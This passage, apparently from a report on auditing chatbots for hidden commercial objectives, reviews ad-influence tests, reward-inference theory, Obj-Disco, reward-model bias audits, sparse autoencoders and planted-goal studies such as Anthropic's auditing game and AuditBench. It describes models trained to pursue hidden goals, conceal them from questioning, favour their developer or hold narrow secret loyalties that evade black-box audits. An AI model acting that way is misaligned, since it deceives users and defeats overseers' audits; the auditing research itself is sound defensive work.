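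Some commercial data offer indirect evidence about whether ads influence ChatGPT's answers. SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* found that the answer cited the advertiser as a source in 3.63% of ad placements. The figure for Google's AI Mode was 11.53%, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows*. ChatGPT's low figure rules out an arrangement in which every advertiser buys a citation. It doesn't rule out a smaller effect, because nobody measured how often ChatGPT would have cited the same companies without the ads. If it would have cited them 2% of the time, for example, 3.63% would be a large increase.

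*ChatGPT не дружит с рекламной выручкой*, a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, describes a study of online shops' records by Christian Schulze and Maximilian Kaiser. They found that visits to shops from ChatGPT's unpaid recommendations fell by about 6–8% after ads began. ChatGPT may have started to recommend shops less often, or users may have clicked on the ads instead. Telling these explanations apart would require answers saved before the ads began.

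### Changing products, personal histories and terms of service

The best time for a test may have passed. AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were* reported that only some eligible users saw ads at first. If OpenAI picked them at random, the other eligible users would have been an ideal comparison group, but the company planned to include everyone within weeks. OpenAI has also revised its ad rules several times since then. An auditor can reduce the effect of such changes by testing users with and without ads at the same time and recording the date and model version, but the result may not apply to the next version.

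Personalisation makes it hard for a test to be both controlled and realistic. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI tests ads for ChatGPT users on Free and Go plans*, users can switch off ad personalisation and clear the data used for it. Doing so makes test accounts easier to compare, but less like the accounts of people who have spent a year telling ChatGPT about their debts or illnesses. An auditor could test new accounts first, then repeat the test with volunteers who agree to have ads turned on or off at random.

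Platforms' terms of service often forbid fake accounts and automated queries. A company that enforces them can close the test accounts partway through, and one that recognises the accounts could treat them differently from real ones. The test also costs advertisers money. If the group that sees ads has 6,500 shopping questions and ads appear on about 26% of them, some advertisers would pay for nearly 1,700 ads that no real shopper sees. Pouryousef and colleagues avoided part of this cost by never clicking on an ad.

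Auditors could avoid the rules on fake accounts by sending their questions through OpenAI's paid developer interface. But that interface doesn't show ChatGPT's ads and may not use the same system prompt, so auditors would be testing a different deployment.

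## Inferring the objective from behaviour or from the reward

Outside tests can show that a commission or an advertisement changes an answer, but they don't reveal the rest of the system's objective. An auditor could try to infer it from a record of the system's choices. This is called inverse reinforcement learning because it reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward and looks for the behaviour that earns the most of it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) proposed the method for learning skills from an expert and for finding out what a natural system, such as an animal, optimises.

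A reward fits the observed behaviour if, at every step, the chosen action leads to at least as much future reward as any other action would. Many rewards meet this condition, including a reward of zero for everything, which fits any behaviour because it makes all actions equally good. Ng and Russell suggest picking the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest gap. This rule of thumb gives the auditor a definite answer, but the system's makers may have used a different reward.

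### Different rewards, same behaviour

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a large family of rewards that all lead to the same best behaviour. Let R(s, a, s′) be the reward for taking action a in situation s and arriving in situation s′. Give every situation an arbitrary number Φ, called its potential, with Φ = 0 once the episode is over. The new reward is

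R_new(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Whatever the system gains by entering a situation, it loses again on leaving. Over a whole episode the additions cancel out, except for the potential of the starting situation, which no action can change. This step is called potential shaping.

Suppose a support chatbot can answer a question at once or ask a follow-up question first. Let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 5 during the follow-up and 0 at the start and end.

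| Event | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 10 | 10 |
| Asks a follow-up question | 0 | 4.5 |
| Answers after the follow-up | 10 | 5 |
| Total for answering at once | 10 | 10 |
| Total for asking first | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9 |

Both rewards favour answering at once by the same amount. But the shaped reward gives 4.5 for prolonging the conversation, so an auditor who recovered it might conclude that the developer rewards engagement.

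Watching the system learn may not help either. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with a shaped reward makes the same updates as one with the original reward and suitably adjusted starting estimates.

How much remains uncertain about the objective depends on what the auditor can observe. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) determined this for many kinds of evidence, assuming an unlimited amount of each. The table gives four of their results.

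| What the auditor observes | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Only the best behaviour | Any change to the reward that keeps the same actions best |
| Noisy behaviour, in which better actions are more likely | Potential shaping, and how an action's reward is divided among its possible outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons between pieces of behaviour of any length | Only the reward for impossible events |
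| Noise-free comparisons between the same pieces | The reward for impossible events, the scale of the reward and sometimes more |

Noisy comparisons reveal more than perfect ones because the frequency of mistakes shows how close two options are. A ranker that always puts the higher score first reveals only the order of the scores. However, this advantage depends on knowing exactly how the noise works, and Skalse and colleagues warn that assumptions about the noise are unlikely to hold perfectly in practice.

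The second row of the table matters when a system moves to a new setting. Suppose 20% of customers buy a product that a shopping assistant recommends. A reward of 5 for each purchase and a reward of 1 for each recommendation are then both worth 1 on average, so under either one the assistant recommends this product over an alternative worth 0.8. If the shop expands to a country where only 10% of customers buy the product, the purchase reward falls to 0.5. An assistant with that reward would switch to the alternative, while one rewarded for recommendations would keep recommending the original product. An auditor who had studied only the first country could not have predicted which would happen. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, for many kinds of evidence, a reward that fits one environment perfectly can be almost arbitrary wherever another environment works differently.

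But a second environment can also help the auditor, who could use data from the new country to tell which reward the assistant had. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show for a common model of noisy behaviour that observations from sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, can resolve the ambiguity.

### Two explanations for one ranking

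The shop's ranker, which scores each item by its user value plus λ times its margin, shows how a change of setting helps. Suppose the ranker now includes some randomness:

P(B ranks first) = σ( β × (score of B − score of A) )

Here σ is the same function that a reward model uses to turn a difference between two rewards into a probability, and β sets how reliably the item with the higher score comes first. At β = 0 both orders are equally likely, and at a very high β the higher-scoring item almost always comes first. Let β be 20.

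With λ = 0.05, B's score is 0.05 higher than A's, so B ranks first with probability σ(20 × 0.05) = σ(1), or about 0.73. If λ is instead zero and B is better for the user by 0.05, the scores differ by the same amount and the probability is the same. Any mixture of the two explanations in which B's score is 0.05 higher also gives this probability, so no number of further rankings of the same two items would help to choose between these explanations.

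The auditor can choose by cutting B's margin from 4 to 1, so that both items earn the shop the same.

| Explanation | B's lead in user value | B first, original margins | B first, equal margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.05 | −0.10 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| λ = 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| λ = 0 | +0.05 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

If λ is 0.05, A now leads by 0.10, and the probability that B ranks first drops to σ(−2), or 0.12. If λ is zero, nothing changes. Twenty rankings with equal margins would nearly always be enough to tell these two explanations apart.

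The auditor can find out how much the margin matters without knowing β. The log odds that B ranks first fall from 1 to −2, so the three extra dollars of margin are worth 3 on this scale. A's lead in user value is worth 2, so each dollar counts half as much as that lead.

Changing the situation works here because the explanations predict different behaviour after some changes, and the auditor has to choose one of those changes. Cutting both margins by a dollar, for example, would not help, because it would leave all the probabilities at 0.73. For the same reason, the counterfactual test changes only who profits.

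### Goals and mistakes

The example assumes that the ranker tends to choose the item with the higher score. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer about human preferences without such an assumption. They divide behaviour into a reward and a planner, the process that turns the reward into actions, including its errors. An observer sees only the actions, and any reward fits them if the observer is free to choose the planner.

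At least four explanations would fit a ranker that puts B first:

- the reward is user value plus a margin term, and the planner picks the item with the highest reward;
- the reward is the negative of that sum, and the planner picks the item with the lowest reward;
- the reward is always zero, and the planner puts B first regardless;
- the reward is 1 for whatever the ranker does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the highest.

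Most people would reject the last three as silly. A natural way to justify this is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and argue in three steps that it doesn't help:

1. Every explanation that fits has to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
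2. The third and fourth explanations consist of the behaviour and a few extra lines of code. They are therefore close to the simplest possible.
3. The second explanation is the first with two minus signs added, so the two are about equally simple.

They also argue that a sensible account of a person is much more complex than the silly ones, because it has to specify exactly how strong each of the person's biases is. This part is a conjecture, and it applies poorly to the shop, because a ranker's true objective may take only one line of code. The sensible explanation would then be about as short as the silly ones, so simplicity still wouldn't favour it.

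Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer has to bring in assumptions about what counts as reasonable behaviour. An auditor of software has an advantage over an observer of people, because the auditor may be able to read the code. The code that sorts the shop's products ranks higher scores first, which rules out the second explanation without those assumptions. An auditor of a chatbot has less to go on, because knowing that training pushed the reward up doesn't establish what the model learned from it.

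Interventions don't remove the problem completely. Suppose the shop has no margin term, but its user-value model has learned to overrate products by 0.05 for each dollar of margin, perhaps because the shop promotes high-margin products heavily and buyers rate familiar products higher. If margin is one of the model's inputs, equalising the margins lowers B's probability to 0.12, the same result as with a deliberate λ.

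For many audits, this ambiguity doesn't matter, since in both cases customers see B because it earns the shop more. But the remedy depends on the case, since the shop would have to delete a term in one and correct its estimates in the other.

### Obj-Disco, step by step

An auditor of the shop can suspect margin from the start, but a chatbot's reward might depend on thousands of features of an answer. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, propose a method called Obj-Disco that describes such a reward in plain language. It uses the reward itself and a series of checkpoints, copies of the chatbot saved at intervals during training. Chen and colleagues assume that a short list of objectives can approximate the reward:

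reward ≈ w₁ × score on objective 1 + w₂ × score on objective 2 + …

The weights w play the same role as the shop's λ. The method builds the list one objective at a time:

1. Each checkpoint answers the same prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. In most tests with public reward models there were five checkpoints, from before training to the end.
2. The program finds what the current list fails to explain. If an answer has a reward of 0.9 and the list predicts 0.6, the residual is 0.3. From 100 random prompts, the program keeps the 25 with the largest residuals.
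3. A language model reads the answers to these prompts in order of training and proposes objectives, such as "increase response length and verbosity".
4. An LLM judge scores the answers on each proposed objective. The program fits the weights on the earlier checkpoints and selects the objective that best improves the prediction for the last one.
5. The program verifies the selected objective in two ways. Several LLM judges must give similar scores when they work from its description, and the average score must follow a simple curve over the course of training.
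6. If the objective passes, it joins the list. The program then returns to the second step until the list has the length that the user asked for.

Chen and colleagues first tested the method on rewards they had built themselves from three known objectives, such as thoroughness and clarity, and then on public reward models. They report that Obj-Disco consistently captured more than 90% of the reward's behaviour. The figure comes from training a second chatbot on the discovered objectives and calculating

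Model-Fit = average true reward of the chatbot trained on the discovered objectives / average true reward of the chatbot trained on the true reward

A Model-Fit of 90% therefore doesn't mean that the method found 90% of the objectives. A chatbot could earn most of the reward without the same priorities, particularly if the missing objective affects few conversations. The percentage also depends on where the reward's zero lies, which is arbitrary for a reward model because only differences between scores affect its predictions. If the two chatbots average 4 and 5, the Model-Fit is 80%. Adding 5 to every score leaves the reward model's preferences unchanged but raises the Model-Fit to 90%.

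A test with people gave a more modest result. Sixteen participants saw an answer from the original trained chatbot and chose the most similar of four other answers. They chose the one from the chatbot trained on Obj-Disco's objectives 35.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They chose the answer from a simpler method, which asked a language model for the whole list of objectives at once, 27.1% of the time, and the untrained model's answer 20.6% of the time. Obj-Disco's objectives capture some of the original behaviour, but participants often didn't see the resemblance.

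### Hidden permissiveness in a helpfulness reward

In a safety case study, Chen and colleagues applied Obj-Disco to a public reward model designed to promote helpful answers. They used the reward model to train a small chatbot on conversations that included harmful requests. In one run, Obj-Disco found three objectives: clearer practical advice (weight 0.35), longer answers (0.27) and "increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts" (0.08). The third was an unwanted side effect of rewarding helpfulness. The researchers read samples from the final chatbot and confirmed the kinds of misbehaviour Obj-Disco had identified.

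In 58.8% of 34 runs, Obj-Disco reported an objective that an LLM judge classified as harmful. The method that asked for the whole list of objectives at once never did. Another version, which chose from 15 objectives prepared in advance, did so in 44.1% of runs, but the difference from Obj-Disco is not statistically significant. If runs are independent, an auditor who ran Obj-Disco three times would have about a 93% chance of finding a harmful objective at least once.

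Repeated runs also create more chances for false alarms. The best evidence on these comes from a follow-up in which the researchers replaced a harmful objective with one that discouraged harmful advice and trained the chatbot again. Ten runs on the new chatbot produced no warnings, which is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 26%.

A commercial interest could be harder to find than permissiveness. Suppose a reward favours one hotel chain, and hotels come up in one prompt in 1,000. A random sample of 100 prompts would have less than a 10% chance of including one about hotels. An auditor who already suspected this bias could supply prompts about travel, but that would test a suspicion rather than discover an unknown objective.

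Obj-Disco also needs access that outsiders rarely have. The auditor must be able to score answers with the developer's reward and run the saved checkpoints, so a copy of the finished model is not enough. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this may rule out closed models, and that storing many copies of a very large model may be impractical. The intermediate checkpoints do seem to matter. In a small comparison, the full method found harmful behaviour in three of four runs, while a version that used only the first and last checkpoints found it in one of four.

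### Auditing reward models directly

An auditor who has the reward model can also test it without a chatbot. The auditor writes two answers that differ in one respect and compares their scores. For example, one answer could recommend the developer's subscription and the other a rival's. If the first scores 0.2 higher, the reward model predicts that people would prefer it σ(0.2), or 55%, of the time. A reward model gives the same answer the same score each time, so this test avoids the random variation in a chatbot's replies. The auditor still needs many pairs, because one product's name may fit a particular sentence better.

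Published audits have mostly looked for biases of style. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured biases in five high-quality reward models. The models still had known problems with length, overconfidence and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They also favoured the styles of particular language models and answers in a certain position. A bias towards one company's style could benefit that company, since other developers who trained on the reward model would make their chatbots sound more like that company's. But such a bias could easily arise by accident, for instance if the training data contained many of that company's answers.

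*RewardExplainer* (2026) generates possible explanations for a reward model's choices, without starting from a list of suspected biases, and filters them with counterfactual tests. From just 50 pairs of answers, it identified six ways a chatbot might exploit the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, including padding, prestigious-sounding language and putting numbers on uncertainty. The researchers then used the explanations to retrain three reward models, which became less susceptible to such features and largely kept their general ability. This improvement supports the explanations, because correcting imaginary biases would probably not have helped.

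Chen and colleagues describe another approach, in which Christian and others searched a reward model's entire vocabulary for the words or word fragments that scored highest and lowest. An auditor could use the same search to check whether a developer's name or a partner's brand scores unusually high.

An auditor without the reward model may still be able to examine the preferences a developer would train it on. *UNMASK* (2026) searches for features that distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones. In the safety section of a public collection of human preferences, certain apologetic refusals had 161 times the odds of being preferred. Longer answers had twice the odds in a section designed not to favour either answer. In a section on following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate features was significant, which could mean there was no bias or that the method could not express it.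 These are associations, and some may be harmless. For example, people may have preferred the refusals because the requests were dangerous, and the apology may have made no difference.

### Recovering goals from other stages of training

Chen and colleagues extended Obj-Disco to the stage before reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers. They treated success at imitation as the reward. On a mixed set of conversations about mathematics, coding and safety, the method found objectives for correct mathematics and for suppressing harmful content. These objectives match the data, but the experiment covered only one small model and didn't test whether the method could find a hidden goal.

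They also compared the objectives that chatbots learned from three public reward models, using the same conversations for each. The first led mainly to factual accuracy and varied vocabulary. The second led to structured explanations, empathy and refusals of harmful requests. The third, a smaller relative of the second, led to vague answers and disclaimers on controversial subjects. All three are meant to measure general quality, so a developer could choose between them without realising that the choice affects whether its chatbot refuses a dangerous request or hedges.

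All these methods describe what training rewarded, and none can show what the finished chatbot learned from it.

### Whether "longer sessions" is a commercial interest

If an auditor applies one of these methods to a chatbot's reward and recovers the objective "longer sessions", the wording may be unreliable evidence that the developer's commercial interest shaped the reward. In the safety case study, the version of Obj-Disco with 15 prepared objectives described the helpfulness reward as promoting "engagement and conversational persistence", with a weight of 0.54. The full method described the same reward as promoting longer and more detailed answers. Such answers don't necessarily lead to longer conversations, and a detailed answer may even end a conversation sooner.

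That example also shows that an objective can sound commercial even if no business interest shaped it. The reward model was free and meant to promote helpfulness, and nothing in the study suggests that anyone earned money when people chatted longer. Raters may have liked answers that ended with an offer of more help.

Even if the reward does favour longer sessions, the developer may profit from them in one product and lose money on them in another. Suppose each extra message costs 0.2 cents to produce and, in a product with ads, brings in an average of 0.5 cents. Ten extra messages then earn the developer a net 3 cents in that product, but cost it 2 cents in one with a flat monthly fee and no ads. Longer conversations might still make subscribers more likely to renew, which the auditor would have to check separately.

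The auditor also needs to know whether users lose anything. Some problems take many messages to solve, and a reward that favours long sessions only in those cases serves the user. The auditor could collect conversations in which the user's problem is already solved and add a closing question designed to keep the user talking. If the reward model scores most of the extended conversations higher than the originals, the reward favours longer conversations even when the user doesn't need them. If the developer also earns more from longer sessions, its interest conflicts with the user's.

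None of this would show that the developer intended the result. *Inverse Reward Design*, by Hadfield-Menell, Abbeel and colleagues, argues that even a reward that designers wrote themselves is only evidence of what they want, and should be interpreted in the context they wrote it for. A recovered reward is even weaker evidence, because the auditor has to infer the reward before inferring anything about the designers. To show that a developer chose the reward to increase its income, the auditor would need records of the choice, such as a memo linking session length to advertising revenue or a rejected version that satisfied users equally well in shorter sessions.

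## Looking inside the model

A trained chatbot stores what it learned from its reward in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. An auditor with a copy of the weights can record the model's internal activity while it writes an answer, then alter that activity and see whether the answer changes. Some auditors also get the training data. Researchers have tested how much this access helps by planting objectives in models and asking other people or models to find them.

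### Sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A single number in the list rarely stands for anything recognisable, because the model represents most concepts with many numbers, and most of those numbers also help represent other concepts.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites the list as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

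activations ≈ f₁ × d₁ + f₂ × d₂ + f₃ × d₃ + …

Each d is a direction, a fixed list of numbers the same length as the original, and each f is the strength of that direction for the current token. Nearly every f is zero for any one token, which is why the method is called sparse. Researchers train the SAE to reproduce the activations as closely as possible under this limit, without specifying any concepts in advance.

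Suppose a travel chatbot had only two activations per token, and the SAE's dictionary contained the direction (1, 0) for hotels and (1, 1) for paid partnerships. The activations (0.9, 0.2) then equal 0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.2 × (1, 1). The SAE separates the two concepts that are mixed in the first activation.

Researchers call these directions features. A feature has no name at first, so they read the texts that activate it most strongly and guess what those texts have in common. They can test the guess by steering, which means adding or subtracting the feature's direction while the model writes. If the chatbot stopped favouring a partner hotel once the auditor subtracted the "paid partnerships" feature, the feature would probably be part of the cause. Without that test, the auditor couldn't rule out that the feature was active only because the conversation mentioned a partnership.

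### The auditing game

The model in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* had learned to exploit 52 supposed errors in reward models, such as favouring recipes with chocolate, that were described in fictional documents. Anthropic defines a model as having an objective if it behaves consistently with pursuing it across many settings, including some not seen in training. The objective is hidden if the model generally doesn't disclose it when asked.

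To check that the model had learned a general objective, the researchers showed it several news articles, one of which described a newly discovered error in reward models, such as a preference for code blocks. When they asked about a different article, the model sometimes put its answer in a code block. Because a model might copy any preference it had just read about, the researchers also tried articles about the preferences of other groups, such as mathematicians. The model followed the supposed preferences of reward models more often than those of other groups. The original Claude 3.5 Haiku, from which they had built the model, showed almost no difference between the two.

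The researchers also trained the model to conceal the objective. They then gave it to four teams who knew only that they were looking for concerning behaviour. Three teams received the weights and a sample of the training data, which included 4.5 million sequences of text, about 450 of which contained the invented documents. To win, a team had to trace the model's odd behaviour to the supposed errors of reward models and list more than 90% of those errors.

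| Team | Access | How it found the documents | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and data | Inspected SAE features active on a sentence about an AI with concerning behaviours | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and data | Catalogued odd behaviours, then inspected related SAE features | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, but no SAEs allowed | Got the model to mention reward models, which gave it terms to search for in the data | 10 |
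| 4 | Outputs only | Did not find them | More than 70 |

Luck helped two of the teams. Team 3 found the documents slightly sooner than it would have through its main method, because an invented name happened to recur in the data. Team 2 got help from hidden notes that the researchers had left in the training data by mistake. Anthropic doesn't think either accident changed the result.

Team 4 identified less than 15% of the behaviours. It couldn't rule out that someone had trained the model to show each one separately, which the training data would have made unlikely. Team 3 had the weights but only prompted the model, so its main advantage over Team 4 was the training data. Casper and colleagues would class access to training data as outside-the-box, not white-box. The comparison is limited, though, because Team 4 also differed in being made up of people from outside Anthropic, and four teams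 of different sizes are too few to rank methods by the hours they took.

### Eight techniques compared

After the game, Anthropic's researchers tried eight techniques on the same model.

| Technique | What the auditor does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | Searches the training data for words | Worked for terms like "AI model", but usually failed for words describing one error |
| Semantic search | Ranks training documents by similarity in meaning to a query | An invented document came 20th for Team 1's sentence |
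| Prefilling | Writes the first words of the model's answer | 11% of answers to one prompt mentioned reward models or RLHF |
| Other personas | Has the model write the user's messages, or continue a text about the assistant | 1.2% and 11.4% of samples revealed the errors |
| Active features | Lists the strongest SAE features on a text | A relevant feature ranked 11th to 51st out of a million on four texts |
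| Causal features | Steers with each feature to see which ones affect an odd behaviour | Found relevant features, but only with unusual settings |
| Assistant features | Lists features that are nearly always active where the assistant's answer begins | 2 of 83 features concerned reward-model errors |
| Noise | Adds random numbers to the activations | Less than 1% of answers revealed anything |

The researchers knew the right answer when they made this comparison, so it shows what each technique can find, but not whether an auditor would have thought of the right query.

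Semantic search with a small, unrelated language model also found the documents from the same sentence, without any access to the audited model. This changed the interpretation of Team 1's success, which had first seemed to show that the SAE had revealed information the model contained but would not output. Both methods may simply have matched one text about misbehaving AI to another.

SAEs did better when the auditor started with an example of the behaviour. If the model puts chocolate in an omelette, searching the training data for similar texts just turns up recipes. According to Anthropic, the features active while the model writes that recipe include some about reward-model errors, and turning those features on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate. This is better evidence for SAEs than Team 1's speed, though Anthropic says it would need more blind tests to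 know whether SAEs help in practice.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues later rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3, which anyone can download, and report similar results in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025). After concealment training, the personas that had worked on Anthropic's model revealed almost nothing. But an existing SAE, trained on the original Llama, contained a feature that became active when the model recommended films, urged people to vote or exploited several other supposed errors. The researchers didn't run a blind test, and an auditor might have missed the feature's meaning because in the original Llama it responds mostly to chemistry and other technical subjects.

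### AuditBench

Testing tools on a single model can't show which ones work in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with planted behaviours for *AuditBench*, also from Llama 3.3. They planted each of 14 behaviours in four models, using two ways of teaching the behaviour (example conversations or documents that described it) and two ways of training the model not to confess.

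The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned a model, used whatever extra tool it had, and made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. An LLM judge counted the audit as a success if any guess was right. The agent audited each model 16 times with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with automatically generated prompts | 58.0% |
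| Writing the user's messages, with automatically generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with automatically generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't need the model's weights. Without the automatic prompts, their techniques did no better than ordinary chat. Agents given plain text completion did not use it at all in two-thirds of their audits.

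White-box tools helped only with some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points under the stronger concealment training. Steering towards honesty did the most harm, because steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads. In other audits, a tool produced good evidence that the agent failed to interpret. When a model had learned to cheat on programming tests, for example, SAE features pointed to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles. A more capable agent might make better use of the same features, so these results are weak evidence against white-box access itself.

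Several of the planted behaviours resemble interests a developer could have:

- Some models promoted themselves, flattered users or tried to make users emotionally attached to them. The agent found these reliably by chatting, since they appeared in ordinary answers.
- Some were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. On one type of model, the agent found this in 1 of 16 audits by chatting, 8 with an SAE and 14 with an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's activations in words. Two of the tools with automatic prompts did slightly better still, at 15 of 16.
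- Some gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. None of the white-box tools helped to find this. When the agent had these models write the user's messages, they produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent identified the favouritism in 15 and 14 of 16 audits on two types of model.

An interest that affects most conversations is much easier to find than one that depends on the subject or the user. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that audits without access to a model's internals rarely detect a narrow loyalty when the auditor doesn't know whom it serves. An auditor looking for commercial interests at least has some obvious beneficiaries to try, starting with the developer.

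### Finding and suppressing a brand promotion

Training and interpreting a new SAE for every model takes a lot of work. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, propose reusing one dictionary for many models. The audit has four steps:

1. The auditor trains a shared dictionary, or atlas, on several reference models and interprets its features once.
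2. For a new model, the auditor fits a linear formula that predicts the model's activations from the atlas features that the same text activates in the reference models.
3. The auditor subtracts the prediction from the actual activations. What remains is the part of the model's activity that the reference models don't account for.
4. A small SAE, trained only on this remainder, turns it into features that the auditor can read.

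Wu and Che tested the method on two models with about 7 billion parameters, Mistral and Qwen, using four other models as the reference panel each time. They trained versions of Mistral and Qwen that promoted a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse, argued for Ptolemy's astronomy or advocated belief in the Flying Spaghetti Monster.

The feature for the planted goal ranked first in all six runs, three for each model family. In the dessert case, the texts that activated it most strongly named the product. On Mistral, the best matching feature from an ordinary SAE ranked 12th on average, and the one from an SAE trained jointly with one other model ranked 9th. Wu and Che count both alternatives as failures, but an auditor who read the top 20 of the roughly 4,000 features in each dictionary would probably have found the goal with any of the three methods. The atlas's saving in training is more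 impressive. Each alternative needed 400 million tokens of training for every new model, whereas the atlas, once built, needed a quick fit on about 53,000 tokens and a small SAE trained on 360 conversations.

Wu and Che then subtracted the six most relevant features while the models wrote. Averaged over the three goals and both models, the share of answers that expressed the planted goal fell from 100% to 58.8% at a subtraction strength of 14, 5.0% at 15 and zero at 16. This is good evidence that the features contribute to the behaviour, but weaker evidence that the goal can be removed without other damage, because a model that produced only bland text would also stop expressing the goal. The control answers never expressed the goals, but they hadn't before the intervention either. Wu and Che acknowledge that subtracting features can make answers generic, and they present the intervention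 as a way to diagnose the behaviour rather than a finished remedy.

The auditors also had the large advantage of knowing roughly what to look for. They needed this knowledge to rank features, which they did by comparing answers to prompts that triggered the goal with answers to prompts that did not. The method also treats anything the reference models share as normal. If all of them had learned to promote their developers' products, the atlas would include that tendency and the method would miss it, just as a comparison with other companies' chatbots would.

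### From planted goals to a diffuse leaning

A real commercial leaning may not centre on anything as specific as Lunaria Mousse. A chatbot shaped by user ratings and several rounds of version selection might end more answers with a question, suggest a paid plan slightly more often and describe its developer a little more kindly. Each habit could be harmless alone, and all of them could arise without any document in the training data mentioning them.

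Success at finding planted goals carries over poorly to such a case, for at least two reasons. First, Anthropic's three winning teams succeeded by finding documents that stated the secret, and Anthropic warns that real training data may not contain any statement of a model's objective. Second, planting a narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of the model, as Sheshadri and colleagues note, so a planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that emerges from training as a whole. The feature that linked so many behaviours in the replication might exist only because the invented documents discussed those behaviours together. Fifty habits learned separately could each leave a faint trace that does not look like a concern for profit.

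Wu and Che's audit of the ordinary Qwen model, in which nobody had planted a goal, comes closest to testing a naturally arising case. The part of Qwen's activity that the atlas didn't explain included a group of features about emergency powers, media restrictions and public order. On 20 selected prompts, repeated 50 times each, Qwen framed every answer about social issues around law and order. Subtracting these features reduced that share to 42%. The result suggests that the method can find a political leaning nobody planted. But all four reference models came from Western developers, an automatic scorer classified the answers, and there is no known right answer to check the finding against, as there is with a planted goal. Because Qwen already used this framing in every answer to the selected prompts, the experiment also tested a strong leaning rather than a faint one.

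A slight bias toward the developer is easier to detect by averaging across many behaviours than by testing each one separately. Suppose a chatbot has 50 behaviours that favour its developer, and the bias raises the rate of each from 20% to 22%. An auditor compares 200 answers per behaviour with 200 from a version trained without the bias. For a single behaviour, the standard error of the difference is about 4 percentage points, too large to detect a 2-point rise reliably. For the average of all 50, it is about 0.6 points if the behaviours vary independently, so a 2-point rise is clearly detectable. The average means little unless the auditor lists the behaviours beforehand and decides which direction favours the developer. The method also requires a version without the bias, which usually only the developer could make.

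Even a clear total would not show whether the model has an objective, in Anthropic's sense, or just a collection of habits. The news-article test could help to decide. An auditor could ask the chatbot to recommend a hotel after showing it an article reporting that its developer now earns a commission from a hotel chain, then repeat the test with an article that names an unrelated company instead. If the chatbot recommends the chain more often when its developer earns the commission, the model has learned to favour the developer's gain even in a situation its training never covered. If it doesn't, the habits probably won't extend to the developer's next product.

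No study described here has planted a diffuse commercial leaning and asked auditors to find it. Such a test could work like this:

1. Researchers train 20 copies of a model on the same ordinary conversations. In 10 of them, the reward includes a small bonus for answers that make a purchase more likely. None of the training text mentions the bonus.
2. The other 10 copies get an equally small bonus for something with no commercial value, such as shorter sentences. Auditors then can't succeed just by noticing that someone changed the reward.
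3. Several teams with different kinds of access examine every copy, without knowing how many have the commercial bonus. They report whether each copy favours anyone's gain, and whose.
4. The researchers count false alarms as well as correct findings, then repeat the test with larger and smaller bonuses.

A team that guessed at random would classify 15 or more of the 20 copies correctly only about 2% of the time. The fourth step matters because the earlier tests hardly measured false alarms. Anthropic's teams knew they were looking for something concerning, and every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour. An AuditBench agent could succeed with one right guess and nine wrong ones, which would be a poor basis for accusing a developer.

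The bonus would still be artificial. Developers could get closer to a real case by giving auditors old versions of their own models without saying what had changed. OpenAI, for example, could use versions of GPT-4o from before and after it added users' ratings to the reward. That update included other changes, so the right answer would be less certain than with a planted bonus, but nobody would have designed the leaning for auditors to find.

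## Whether the system has to take part in its own audit

An auditor could ask a chatbot whether it serves its maker's profit instead of searching its weights for a commercial leaning. The question is easy to ask, but the training that the auditor wants to investigate also shapes the answer. Auditors who use language models to write test questions or score answers have a related problem, because these models often come from the same few companies whose products need auditing.

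### Three roles in an audit

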